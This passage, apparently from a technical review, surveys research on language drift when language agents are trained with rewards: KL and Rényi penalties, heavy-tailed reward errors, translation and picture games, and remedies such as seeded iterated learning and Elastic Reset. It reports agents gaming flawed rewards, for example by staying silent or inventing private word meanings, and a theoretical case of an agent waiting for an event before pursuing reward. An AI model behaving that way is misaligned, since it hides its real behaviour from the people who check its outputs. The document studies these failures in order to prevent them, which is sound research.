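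Sullivan and Koller also argue that a model's chains of thought can lose their ordinary meaning. On a task that people usually fail, most human chains of thought lead to wrong answers. If a model's answers improve while its chains of thought stay as they were, it must be giving right answers after faulty derivations, so the derivations no longer mean what they did. This is a good argument about a model whose chains of thought do stay the same. But filtering changes them by making the rare correct derivations common, and each derivation can keep its ordinary meaning.

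However, filtering by the answer alone may not select sound derivations. If the answer is a whole number between 1 and 1,000, guessing succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and the filtered texts could all be faulty derivations that happened to end in the right number. These texts would be fluent but would mislead a reader who trusted their reasoning, so the filter would have to check the derivation too. And if no person has solved the problem, there may be nothing to filter. New reasoning can be written in plain English, as new mathematical proofs usually are, but the calculation does not show that training would find it in that form.

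The third theorem also leaves the size of the trade-off open. Sullivan and Koller note that a little drift may be enough for good performance on some tasks. Their experiments compare supervised training with RLVR and did not test this theorem. They suggest that the theorem may explain why language constraints have lowered the accuracy of reasoning models, but it guarantees only some loss, however tiny, so it cannot explain a measurable loss.

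In practice, RLVR often behaves somewhat like a filter. *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) examined which correct solutions a model can realistically find in a limited number of attempts. Across a range of reasoning benchmarks, training removed more of these solutions than it added, even though single-attempt accuracy improved. Losing solutions this way increases forward KL, but it doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones harder to read.

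### Rare nonsense with a huge reward

The calculation for filtered text assumes the reward is correct. A program can check a sum reliably, but a model trained to predict human approval will give some bad texts high scores. Kwa and colleagues write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the text's real quality and X is the error. They ask whether a KL penalty limits the damage X can do.

The limits of these penalties depend on how common extreme rewards are under the reference model. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within that divergence of the reference model.

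The reason is that KL divergence is an average. Suppose the reference model writes a certain nonsense string once in a billion messages, and the agent writes it once in a hundred. The divergence is

$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{1-10^{-9}} \approx 0.161 - 0.010 = 0.151$$

The agent has made the string ten million times more likely, with a penalty of only 0.15 nats. If a scoring error gives the string 1,000 points, the average reward rises by 10 points. Someone who checked 20 of the agent's messages would have an 82% chance of seeing no nonsense.

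The proof then makes the nonsense rarer and its reward larger. In each row below, the agent writes a text worth t points with probability 10/t, which adds about 10 points to its average reward.

| Reward t of the rare text | How often the agent writes it | KL cost if the reference probability is t⁻³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if it is e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
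| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence falls towards zero while the gain stays the same, so no penalty coefficient is high enough to rule out every such policy. With a light tail, the divergence stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for the case where measured reward can be arbitrarily high while real quality is no better than the reference model's. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They show that such policies exist, but not whether training would find them.

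Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are independent of quality. The optimal policy under a KL penalty weights each text by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β), where V is the text's quality and X is the error. Better texts therefore gain probability regardless of the errors, and Kwa and colleagues prove that quality can rise without limit as β falls, provided that quality has no upper limit.

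Independence between quality and the reward's errors is a strong assumption, though. In one example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward makes errors only on texts of middling quality. The spread of these errors is twice that of quality. As one selects texts with higher and higher measured reward, their average quality tends to zero, the same as before selection, because the highest scores come from middling texts with large errors.

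A bounded reward also prevents the catastrophe. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, writing a particular string 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the average reward. If the penalty for doing so is 0.15 nats multiplied by β, this is worthwhile only when β is below about 0.066. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to RLVR or to a negotiation over a fixed pot of points.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2. The score distributions looked light-tailed or at worst ambiguous. They also searched for the strings that Starling 7B-alpha, the larger reward model, scored highest. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2, compared with −21 for a one-in-a-billion string. A model that wrote it 1% of the time would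 diverge from Llama 2 by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. Random-looking strings like this one are too improbable to raise the average reward much without a large divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and future reward models may behave differently.

A different penalty can close the gap even when tails are heavy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α greater than 1:

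$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_m p(m)\left(\frac{\pi(m)}{p(m)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders raise the probability ratio to a power before averaging, so a rare but extreme departure dominates the total. At α = 2, the penalty for the nonsense string rises from 0.15 nats to ln(0.01²/10⁻⁹), about 11.5. The penalty for the filtered human text is 6.9 nats at every order, because filtering multiplies the probability of every successful text by the same factor. Higher orders are therefore useful for readability, since they penalize rare nonsense much more heavily without increasing the penalty for selecting good human writing.

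Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the reward can rise if its tail shrinks roughly like e^(−t^θ), for any positive θ. The t⁻³ tail in the table is heavier, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a similar limit at α = 2 for any reward with finite variance, including this one.

They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using a small reward model, raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power to create heavy tails. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model, used only for evaluation, first rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, that score generally rose and levelled off. The comparison somewhat favours the higher orders, because Rényi divergence never decreases with α, so keeping β at 1 also made their penalty stronger. The heavy tails were also artificial, and neither reward model measured whether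 people could follow the text.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) repairs the reward instead. It trains a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers and finds that a KL penalty is then unnecessary. With an ordinary reward model, policies did much better against human-written responses when trained with the penalty than without it. A pessimistic reward model removes one reason for the penalty, but it keeps the text readable only if the reward also depends on readability.

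### Staying close to an imitation of people

The filtered-text calculation also uses human text as the reference. Developers have only a language model that imitates human text, and an agent that stays close to the model is not guaranteed to stay close to human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) first prove this with a small example in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose people never write a certain phrase, the reference model writes it 1% of the time because it has not seen enough text to rule it out, and the trained agent also writes it 1% of the time. The agent's divergence from the reference is then zero, and the divergence of human text from the reference is only 0.01, but the agent's divergence from human text is infinite.

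The problem arises because imitation training minimises a forward KL, which does little to stop the reference model from assigning probability to text that people would not write. The penalty keeps KL(agent‖reference) small, but this still lets the agent produce that text.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that this freedom is greatest in unfamiliar situations. It concerns an ideal imitator that keeps every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. We can take any hypothesis that fits the data so far and add the clause "if event E ever happens, pursue the reward from then on." If E has never happened, both versions fit the data equally well, so the imitator can't reject the modified one. It can only give the modified version less weight, halving it for each extra bit in the program.

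If an agent waits for E and then pursues the reward, its KL divergence is therefore at most the length of the added clause. A 20-bit clause limits the divergence to 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9 nats, however long the agent behaves this way afterwards. The clause has to describe the event, the goal and a target level of reward, so the guarantee is weakest when these are simple. More training data help only by raising the complexity of the simplest events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity rises extremely slowly.

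Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the open model Mixtral served as both the student and the reference model. A classifier rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Fixed penalties worked badly because the agent never learned when β was high, and when β was low it ignored the penalty once it found a high-scoring strategy. The researchers therefore gave the agent a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

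The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty message from the teacher tended to draw an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral (0.5 out of 1), and many empty turns fitted into one conversation. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, Mixtral assigned high probability to continued silence, so further empty turns added almost nothing to it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000, the frequency that corresponds to 10 nats, would keep silent in the same way. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model better than the 10-nat agents in 85% of cases and better than the 20-nat agents in 89%.

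This weakens the main advantage of a whole-message penalty, which is that the penalty for bad grammar adds up over a long text. The reference model bases its predictions on what the agent has already written. If the agent changes its English in a simple and regular way, the reference model may start to assign the change a high probability, and most of the penalty would then fall on the first few sentences. Cohen and colleagues tested silence, not a private code, so this is an extrapolation, but the mechanism is the same. It also explains why the penalty varies between kinds of nonsense. The string that Kwa and colleagues found was penalized heavily because it had no pattern that the reference model could use to predict it.

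When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, even though the average divergence per token fell. A low average divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that an agent still writes as people do.

The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. The ideal imitator cannot be built, and the theorem relies on reward-seeking itself being simple to describe, whereas silence was a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance would not necessarily do better. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two models assign to the same set of outcomes, only reward-maximising actions become more likely. Limiting KL divergence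 at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference model stays impossible.

Cohen and colleagues propose making the reference model pessimistic. It would use a set of plausible models of human behaviour and give each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model gives a phrase 1% and another gives it zero, an equal average gives 0.5%, while the pessimistic reference gives zero. As long as the set includes the true model of human behaviour, an agent's divergence from the pessimistic reference is never smaller than its divergence from people, so limiting the first also limits the second. The pessimistic probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent stops and asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues could not test this, because nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic reference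 for a large language model.

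## Translation games: drift measured against a known correct message

The proofs describe ideal agents. Real ones are hard to test because in most tasks nobody knows exactly what the agent should have written. A negotiator can word a good offer in many ways. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem with a game in which every message has a known correct version. One agent translates a French sentence into English, a second translates that English into German, and the reward depends only on the German. The sentences come from Multi30k, a collection of 30,000 picture captions in several languages, so the researchers had a human English version of every message, which the agents never saw during the game.

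Both agents were small recurrent networks that had first been trained to translate using transcripts of TED talks. During the game, the second agent learned to produce the correct German from whatever English it received. The first agent learned by policy gradients, and its reward was the log-probability that the second agent gave to the correct German.

Lee and colleagues scored the English with BLEU, the standard automatic measure of translation quality. BLEU calculates the share of words in a translation that also occur in a human reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, on a scale from 0 to 100, with a deduction if the translation is shorter than the reference. If the reference is "a child sitting on a rock formation" and an agent's only mistake is writing "punk" for "child", the shares are 6/7, 4/6, 3/5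 and 2/4, and the score is 64.

Writing "kid" for "child" would also score 64. "Child sitting on rock formation" is easy to understand, but it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so it would score zero on its own (in practice, BLEU pools the counts over a whole test set). BLEU therefore detects movement away from the reference very precisely, but we need other evidence to tell whether that movement would mislead a reader.

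Nothing in the reward encouraged the first agent to end its sentence, so it kept repeating words. Because long messages lower BLEU whatever else they contain, Lee and colleagues cut off each English message at the length of the French original.

### What each anchor restored

The table gives averages over three training runs. The likelihood reward came from a language model trained on Wikipedia articles, on MS COCO picture captions, or on both plus Flickr30k, another caption collection. The picture score came from a separate model that measures how well a sentence matches an image.

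| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward + pictures | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward + likelihood (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward + likelihood (MS COCO) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Task reward + likelihood (all three) | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Task reward + likelihood (Wikipedia) + pictures | 23.65 | 27.87 |
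| Task reward + likelihood (MS COCO) + pictures | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| Task reward + likelihood (all three) + pictures | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Most of the improvement in German came from the second agent adapting to captions, which raised the German score from 16.30 to 22.37 while the English stayed fixed. Training the first agent on the task reward alone raised the German score by only 2 more points and lowered the English score by almost 15.

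The likelihood reward recovered most of that loss and also improved the German, the measure of task performance in this game. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by narrowing the range of codes the agents could try. A network trained directly from French to German on the same captions scored 30.73, higher than any of the agent pairs.

Which text the language model was trained on mattered more than how much. The model trained on MS COCO captions preserved English better than the one trained on all three collections, presumably because the captions were closer to the sentences the agents had to write.

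Pictures alone barely improved the English, whose score rose from 12.38 to 14.20. Added to a likelihood reward, they brought a further 1 to 2 points. This gain is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, which had standard deviations of up to 1.9. Lee and colleagues found the gain statistically significant for every language model, but their test compared sentences from one typical run of each kind, so it did not account for variation between runs. The picture model was also well prepared for this game because it had been trained on the English captions in Flickr30k, and Multi30k consists of translations of captions from that collection.

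### Better fluency and worse meaning

A separate language model assigned slightly higher probability to the English of the agents trained with only a likelihood reward than to that of the agents also trained with pictures. The agents also trained with pictures had the higher BLEU scores, so a developer who checked only fluency would have chosen the agents that had drifted further.

Lee and colleagues also measured what share of the words in the human reference the agents produced, this time on sentences from the talks. With the task reward alone, they produced 57% of the determiners (such as "a" and "the"), 38% of the nouns and 32% of the adjectives. Adding the likelihood reward raised determiners to 72% but left nouns at 39% and lowered adjectives to 21%. Pictures brought adjectives back to 33%. The likelihood reward mostly restored words that make a sentence grammatical, while some words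 that describe the scene were lost.

One caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The agent trained on the task reward alone wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several more times. With the likelihood reward, the message became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks. This is much easier to read, but it omits the jacket's colour, as does the German translation. With pictures added, the agent wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table".

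The quotation marks came from the anchor. They are common in the text used to train many language models and rare in captions, so an agent can raise its likelihood reward by adding some. Because the likelihood reward is higher for common words, it also narrowed the agents' vocabulary. On the captions, they used 2,438 different tokens, compared with 3,046 in the human references and 3,197 under the task reward alone. Adding pictures raised the count only to 2,550, so it restored the meaning of the messages more than their variety.

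An agent trained without the likelihood reward came to use "punk" to mean "child". Its partner learned the new meaning and correctly translated "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" as a child sitting on a rock. Lee and colleagues saw fewer such swaps with the likelihood reward, and none once they also added pictures.

### Imitating a drifted copy, briefly

Pictures don't help in most tasks, and a likelihood reward needs a language model suited to the subject. Lu and colleagues proposed *seeded iterated learning*, which uses neither pictures nor a likelihood reward. It starts with a pretrained sender and receiver and repeats a cycle. The numbers are for the translation game.

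1. Copy both agents. The originals are the students and the copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for 4,000 steps. They get better at it and begin to drift.
3. Have the teacher sender write its most probable English message for each of many French sentences, and train the student sender to imitate these messages for only 200 steps.
4. Train the student receiver for 300 steps to work with the new student sender.
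5. Discard the teachers and begin again from the students.

Seeded iterated learning is based on research into how human languages evolve. In the linguist Simon Kirby's model of iterated learning, each generation learns the language from a limited sample of what the previous one said. Regular patterns survive because a learner can work them out from a few examples, while arbitrary exceptions tend to die out. In the seeded version, the short imitation phase takes the place of the limited sample.

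Two results support this explanation. In most cycles, the student's English was more probable under a language model than that of the teacher it had just imitated, so imitation filtered out some of the drift. And when Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary reward training, the English deteriorated at once, because the method had repeatedly removed drift without removing the incentive to drift.

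### The Lewis game

Lu and colleagues first tested the method in a Lewis game, a signalling game whose artificial language is simple enough to check word by word. Each object has five properties with five possible values each, so there are 3,125 possible objects. The language has 25 words, one for each value of each property. The sender describes an object in five words, and the receiver has to reconstruct it. The *task score* is the share of properties the receiver gets right, and the *language score* is the share of words that agree with the original language.

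The agents learned the language from only 10 objects, because with more examples they solved the game outright. They then played with 30 other objects, and the researchers tested them on the rest. Both scores started at about 65%.

Reward training alone improved both scores, and so did supervised replay, which kept training the agents on the original 10 objects. But with both methods, the final task score was higher than the language score, so the receiver was reconstructing some properties from words that were wrong in the original language. In one case, Lu and colleagues saw the sender gradually replace the correct word for a value with the word for a neighbouring value. Seeded iterated learning scored well above both methods on both measures.

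The length of each phase mattered. When the teachers trained too briefly, imitation kept interrupting their progress on the task, and when they trained too long, they had drifted before the student began to copy them. Lu and colleagues had expected long imitation to do harm too, since a student that copies everything also copies the drift. Longer imitation did no harm when the student learned only from the teacher's single best message for each object, but it lowered the language score when the student imitated the teacher's full set of probabilities. Withholding those probabilities from the student therefore helps limit drift.

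### Seeded iterated learning against supervised replay

In the translation game, Lu and colleagues compared their method with supervised replay at three values of the weight α. They replaced policy gradients with the Gumbel straight-through estimator, which passes an approximate error signal from the receiver back through the words to the sender. Besides BLEU, they measured how improbable the English was under a language model trained on captions (lower is more fluent), and how often an image model could use each message to pick the right picture out of 20.

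| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Improbability | Right picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task reward alone | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Task reward, capped length | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| Replay, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Replay, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Replay, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
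| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Capping message length alone restored 9 points of English BLEU, since much of the drop without a cap came from padding at the end of messages. Fluency hardly improved, as the text left after removing the padding was nearly as odd.

Replay shows the trade-off its formula suggests, since a low weight allowed drift and a high one lowered the German score. Seeded iterated learning reached the best German score and the most fluent English without any further human text. But replay at α = 1 did slightly better on the two measures that depend on meaning, with an English BLEU of 29.73 and the right picture identified 23.7% of the time. The choice between them depends on whether a developer can give up about one point of German BLEU for a small gain in accuracy.

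A study with 22 people did not settle the question. When they saw the French original and two translations, they preferred seeded iterated learning to replay in 63% of comparisons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They preferred either method to the original translator 60% of the time. When they did not see the French, they preferred the original translator's English to that of either method. Its sentences read better, but Lu and colleagues believe they were less accurate. The only clear results were that people disliked the agents trained on the task reward alone and preferred human captions to everything else.

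Lu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which did worse than no anchor on both English and German. When they removed its entropy term, leaving only the likelihood reward, the sender did better than with no anchor but still drifted more than with seeded iterated learning. They think the entropy term encouraged exploration and so made the drift worse. This seems to contradict the mathematical case for KL, which treats the entropy term as an advantage. However, their reference model had learned only what captions look like and did not see the French sentence, so the penalty pushed the sender towards the whole range of possible captions, whatever the French sentence was about.

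None of these scores came from a good translator. For a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the original network wrote "a man named after a rock man". After seeded iterated learning, it wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". Rare words still caused drift under every method. Even an anchor that perfectly preserved the network's original English would have kept its mistakes.

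### Combining the two methods

Both methods had weaknesses that the first comparison missed. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, trained the agents for longer and found that, with replay, the English BLEU score suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps in repeated runs. A larger replay weight delayed the collapse but lowered the German score.

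Lu and colleagues attributed the collapse to a conflict between the sender's two training objectives. Each training step combines a change that would improve the German with one that would improve the fit to human text. For most of the training, these two changes were unrelated on average, but around the time of the collapse they began to point in opposite directions. The timing fits the explanation, but Lu and colleagues did not establish that the conflict caused the collapse. They suspect that the conflict arose because the human text consisted of talks while the game used captions.

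Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, and its trained sender wrote ordinary English, but the sender no longer gave much probability to many of the sentences people write. It assigned much lower probabilities to human translations of the French sentences than the replay agents did, so its forward KL divergence from human text was larger than theirs.

The combined method adds supervised replay to the teacher's training in seeded iterated learning. The teacher trains on both the task and human text, while the student only imitates the teacher and so avoids conflicting training signals. The combined method matched the German scores of both original methods, ended with the highest English BLEU and avoided the late collapse over 200,000 steps. It also gave human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning did, though not as high as replay did. A simpler variant, which mixed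 human sentences into the teacher's messages for the student to imitate, was hard to tune and never did as well. The combined method took 24 hours to train, the same as replay, compared with 18 for seeded iterated learning.

### A failed reproduction

In *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues repeated the game in 2022 and found much less drift. With recurrent networks and the task reward alone, English BLEU fell by 2.6 points, from 32.6 to 30.0. Lee and colleagues and Lu and colleagues had both reported falls of almost 15 points. German BLEU rose by 12.3 points, more than in either earlier study.

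One difference is that the new agents were better translators before the game began. This may have protected them, since the two-button game also ends in the wrong code only if the players start out poorly trained. The researchers also prepared the text and computed the updates slightly differently. Noukhovitch and colleagues consider the most important difference to be when training stops. In the earlier studies, the German score levelled off while the English kept getting worse, so part of the reported drift came from training that no longer improved the German. Their own runs stopped at about the point where the sum of the two scores was highest. A developer can do the same only with a way to measure the English, which the game provides but most tasks do not.

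Researchers failed to reproduce seeded iterated learning, even after months of work with its inventors. In their experiments, the method lowered the English score by 4.9 points and raised the German score by only 6.3. The method depends on the student becoming better than its teacher, which never happened. The researchers attribute the failure to differences in the pretrained models. The original success was consistent over five runs, so it probably was not luck, but it evidently depends on conditions that nobody has identified.

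The same study also tested whether the receiver had drifted, by giving it human English to translate into German. The receivers did well under every method, including training on the task reward alone. They had learned the sender's altered English without forgetting ordinary English. Drift in this game would therefore have done little harm to a system that only has to understand people, such as one that takes flight bookings, but it is a risk when people have to read what the system writes.

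### Elastic Reset

The last method tested in this game changes the agent's weights directly. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, keep a running average of the weights during training:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.99\,\bar\theta + 0.01\,\theta$$

Here θ stands for the agent's current weights and θ̄ for their average. At regular intervals during training, the method replaces the agent's weights with the average, then resets the average to the original pretrained weights. In the translation game, the resets came every 23,000 updates in runs of 50,000. The researchers also applied a very small KL penalty. They used small, six-layer transformers.

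| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Only the second agent learns | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| Task reward alone | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 27.3 | 28.2 |
| KL penalty | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| Supervised replay | 35.2 | 32.2 |
| Reset to the original weights | 33.3 | 32.5 |
| Reset to the average only | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| Elastic Reset | 36.3 | 32.9 |

Elastic Reset kept the English at its original level and scored only 0.3 points lower on German than training with the task reward alone. Supervised replay kept the English almost as good but lost a full point on German. The KL penalty did not lower the German score, but it did little for the English. Like the penalty Lu and colleagues tried, it used a general language model that was not given the French sentence, so the result is weak evidence about how well a penalty based on the agent's own starting point would work.

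The scores were measured 4,000 updates after the second reset, which left little time for new drift. But the training curves show that the improvement lasted longer than that. After the first reset, the German recovered within 5,000 updates, and the English did not fall back to its previous low.

The reason the method works is less clear. The average loses 1% of its old content at every update, so after 23,000 updates the original weights make up about one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of it. Because the average reflects only the last few hundred updates, resetting it to the original weights should make no lasting difference. In the table, leaving out that step gave practically the same scores. The benefit in this game therefore seems to come from averaging out recent random changes. If so, much of the drift was noise that the task reward had failed to correct, rather than a code that the agents needed.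 On a different task, completing film reviews with GPT-2, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that both steps helped, which this arithmetic does not explain.

They also applied Elastic Reset to LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, training it to give answers to technical questions that users would vote for. They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning under the same KL penalty.

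| Model | Gain in reward | Perplexity of human answers | Programming problems solved at first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% |
| KL penalty | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% |
| KL penalty + Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% |

The resets preserved a skill that declined under the penalty alone, with no loss of reward. This is the only evidence from these studies that one of their anchors works on a larger model, but it concerns fluency and programming ability, and there was no known correct answer for checking the meaning of the model's output. Noukhovitch and colleagues add that the method is sensitive to when the resets happen, which they decided by judging when a model seemed to be overfitting.

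### Larger translation models

Nobody appears to have repeated the French–English–German game with a large language model in 2025 or 2026. Translation researchers have instead added constraints to their training to limit drift. *Learning to translate by learning to communicate* (2022) trained mBART-large, a pretrained multilingual translation model, on a picture game and included a KL penalty because earlier studies had found drift. *Mending the Holes* (2026) trains a language model to translate without using human translations. Its reward combines an automatic quality score with checks on the language of the output and on whether its words line up with those of the source, because the model could exploit the quality score alone. Together, these checks resemble the form and meaning constraints of Lee and colleagues.

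The game most similar to the original gave a more encouraging result. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) had a model translate English into another language and back, and rewarded it for recovering the original English. They used translation models with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters and six languages, including Wolof, Dyula and Russian. The intermediate translation earned no reward of its own, like the English in the earlier game, and human translations were available to check it against.

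The middle text improved in all six languages with both models on chrF++, a measure similar to BLEU that also compares sequences of letters. The average score rose from 33.5 to 36.5 for the smaller model and from 35.5 to 38.2 for the larger one. A separate language model also assigned the text a higher probability after training in five of the six languages, and almost the same probability in the sixth, Bhojpuri.

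This test was gentler than the original. Attia and Fikri applied a KL penalty and trained for only two passes through 6,000 sentences. More importantly, they trained the model only on translating back. The first translation changed because the same network handles both directions, but no update directly reinforced a message for being easy to translate back. In Lee and colleagues' game, that direct pressure on the sender caused the drift. The result shows that a round-trip reward can improve the intermediate translation, but it doesn't show what a large model would do under the original conditions.

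Translation also favours preserving meaning, because the German has to convey nearly everything in the French sentence, and so the English in between must too. In a negotiation, the partner may need only a few numbers. And since the sender takes no action after writing, researchers cannot use the game to detect an agent that says one thing and does another. Sullivan and Koller found drift in modern transformers rewarded only for correct answers, but a problem has many valid derivations, so drift in a chain of thought cannot be measured against a single reference text, as it is here against the English caption.

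## Picture and instruction games: separating grammar from meaning

In the translation game, each message has a known correct version. In a *referential game*, a speaker describes a picture, and a listener has to pick it out from among others. Many descriptions can be right, so there is no single text to compare them with. Researchers can instead test meaning after training by putting a person in the listener's place and seeing whether they can find the picture from the description alone.

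### Messages that only resemble English

In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) trained two small networks on this game with photographs. The sender saw the target and wrote up to 14 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and the receiver chose among 128 photographs. The networks began with no language, invented a code and won 95.65% of rounds with it. To make the code more like English, Havrylov and Titov added a KL penalty towards a language model trained on picture captions, an early use of such a penalty on messages between agents.

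With the penalty, the agents won 52.51% of rounds, the same rate as a receiver trained and tested on human captions. The messages also distributed information across words more as English does. In English, a few content words carry most of the meaning, so a message loses much of its meaning when the most important word is deleted. That deletion lowered the receiver's probability for the right picture by 0.287 with human captions, 0.258 with the penalised code and 0.193 with the unpenalised one.

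None of this gave the words their English meanings. Havrylov and Titov warn that "red" in the messages may refer to blue things, because the language model has no access to the pictures. They did not test the messages on people.

The penalty also worked against the task. Write t for the picture, q for the sender and p for the language model. Averaged over pictures, the penalty splits into two parts:

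$$\mathbb{E}_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(m\mid t)\,\|\,p(m)\big) = I(t;m) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m)\,\|\,p(m)\big)$$

The first part is the mutual information, which measures how much a message reveals about the picture. Choosing reliably among 128 pictures takes at least ln 128, or about 4.9 nats, of this information. The second part is zero if the sender's messages, taken together, have the same distribution as captions. Even a perfect English speaker would therefore be penalized for being informative, which probably explains part of the fall in success.

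Havrylov and Titov's other remedy was to train the sender to caption pictures while it played the game. Its captions were about one word longer than those of a sender trained only on captions, and scored about the same on standard measures. Havrylov and Titov did not report how well this sender did in the game.

### Changing the captioner or choosing among its captions

Lazaridou and colleagues started from a network that could already write English captions and tested the results on people. The pictures were clip-art scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. The speaker had to describe a target picture so that a listener could tell it from one similar picture. When people received the captioner's most probable caption, they chose correctly 78% of the time. Randomly chosen human captions did little better, at 81%, because a true caption often fits both pictures. To do better, a speaker has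 to learn which details to mention.

Lazaridou and colleagues compared three ways to teach this. *Reward fine-tuning* updates the captioner using the listener's success as the reward, with or without a KL penalty for drifting from the original captioner. *Multi-task training*, a form of supervised replay, also keeps training the captioner on human captions. *Reranking* freezes the captioner, samples 20 captions of the target from it and trains a separate small network to choose one.

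They tried two kinds of reranker. The *product of experts* multiplies the caption's probability under the captioner by a learned score for the caption given both pictures, and a variant uses the score alone. The *noisy channel* multiplies the caption's probability by the estimated chance that a listener picks the target after reading it. Suppose the captioner gives "Mike has a hat" 20% and "a bear is scaring Mike" 15%, but both pictures show the hat and only the target shows the bear. If the estimated chances of a correct choice are 50% and 95%, the products are 0.10 and 0.14, so the reranker ranks the bear caption higher.

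The table gives results for the harder pairs of pictures. Fluency is the message's log-probability under a language model that is not given the picture, and fit is its log-probability under one that is given the target. Values closer to zero are better.

| Speaker | Fluency | Fit | Trained partner | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, no game training | −8.6 | −7.7 | 77% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | −442.0 | −279.6 | 82% | 62% |
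| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | −11.8 | −10.8 | 79% | 69% |
| Multi-task, caption weight 0.1 | −18.1 | −19.7 | 94% | 71% |
| Multi-task, caption weight 1 | −10.7 | −10.6 | 90% | 69% |
| Product of experts, learned score only | −10.2 | −8.8 | 92% | 81% |
| Product of experts, with caption probability | −9.0 | −7.9 | 91% | 78% |
| Noisy channel | −10.0 | −8.6 | 83% | 86% |

Every method that changed the captioner's weights made it worse at communicating with people than before the game, though the KL penalty restored most of the grammar. For one picture, the speaker trained without the penalty wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word, while the speaker trained with it wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but wrong about the scene. Some of the meaning was lost even though the penalty's reference model, unlike Havrylov and Titov's, took the picture as input.

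*Cooperative image captioning* (2019) used a loss that rewards similarity to human captions of the same picture, a remedy close to multi-task training. The paper points out that people wrote those captions without having to distinguish the picture from another. A useful extra detail can therefore count as unnatural by this measure.

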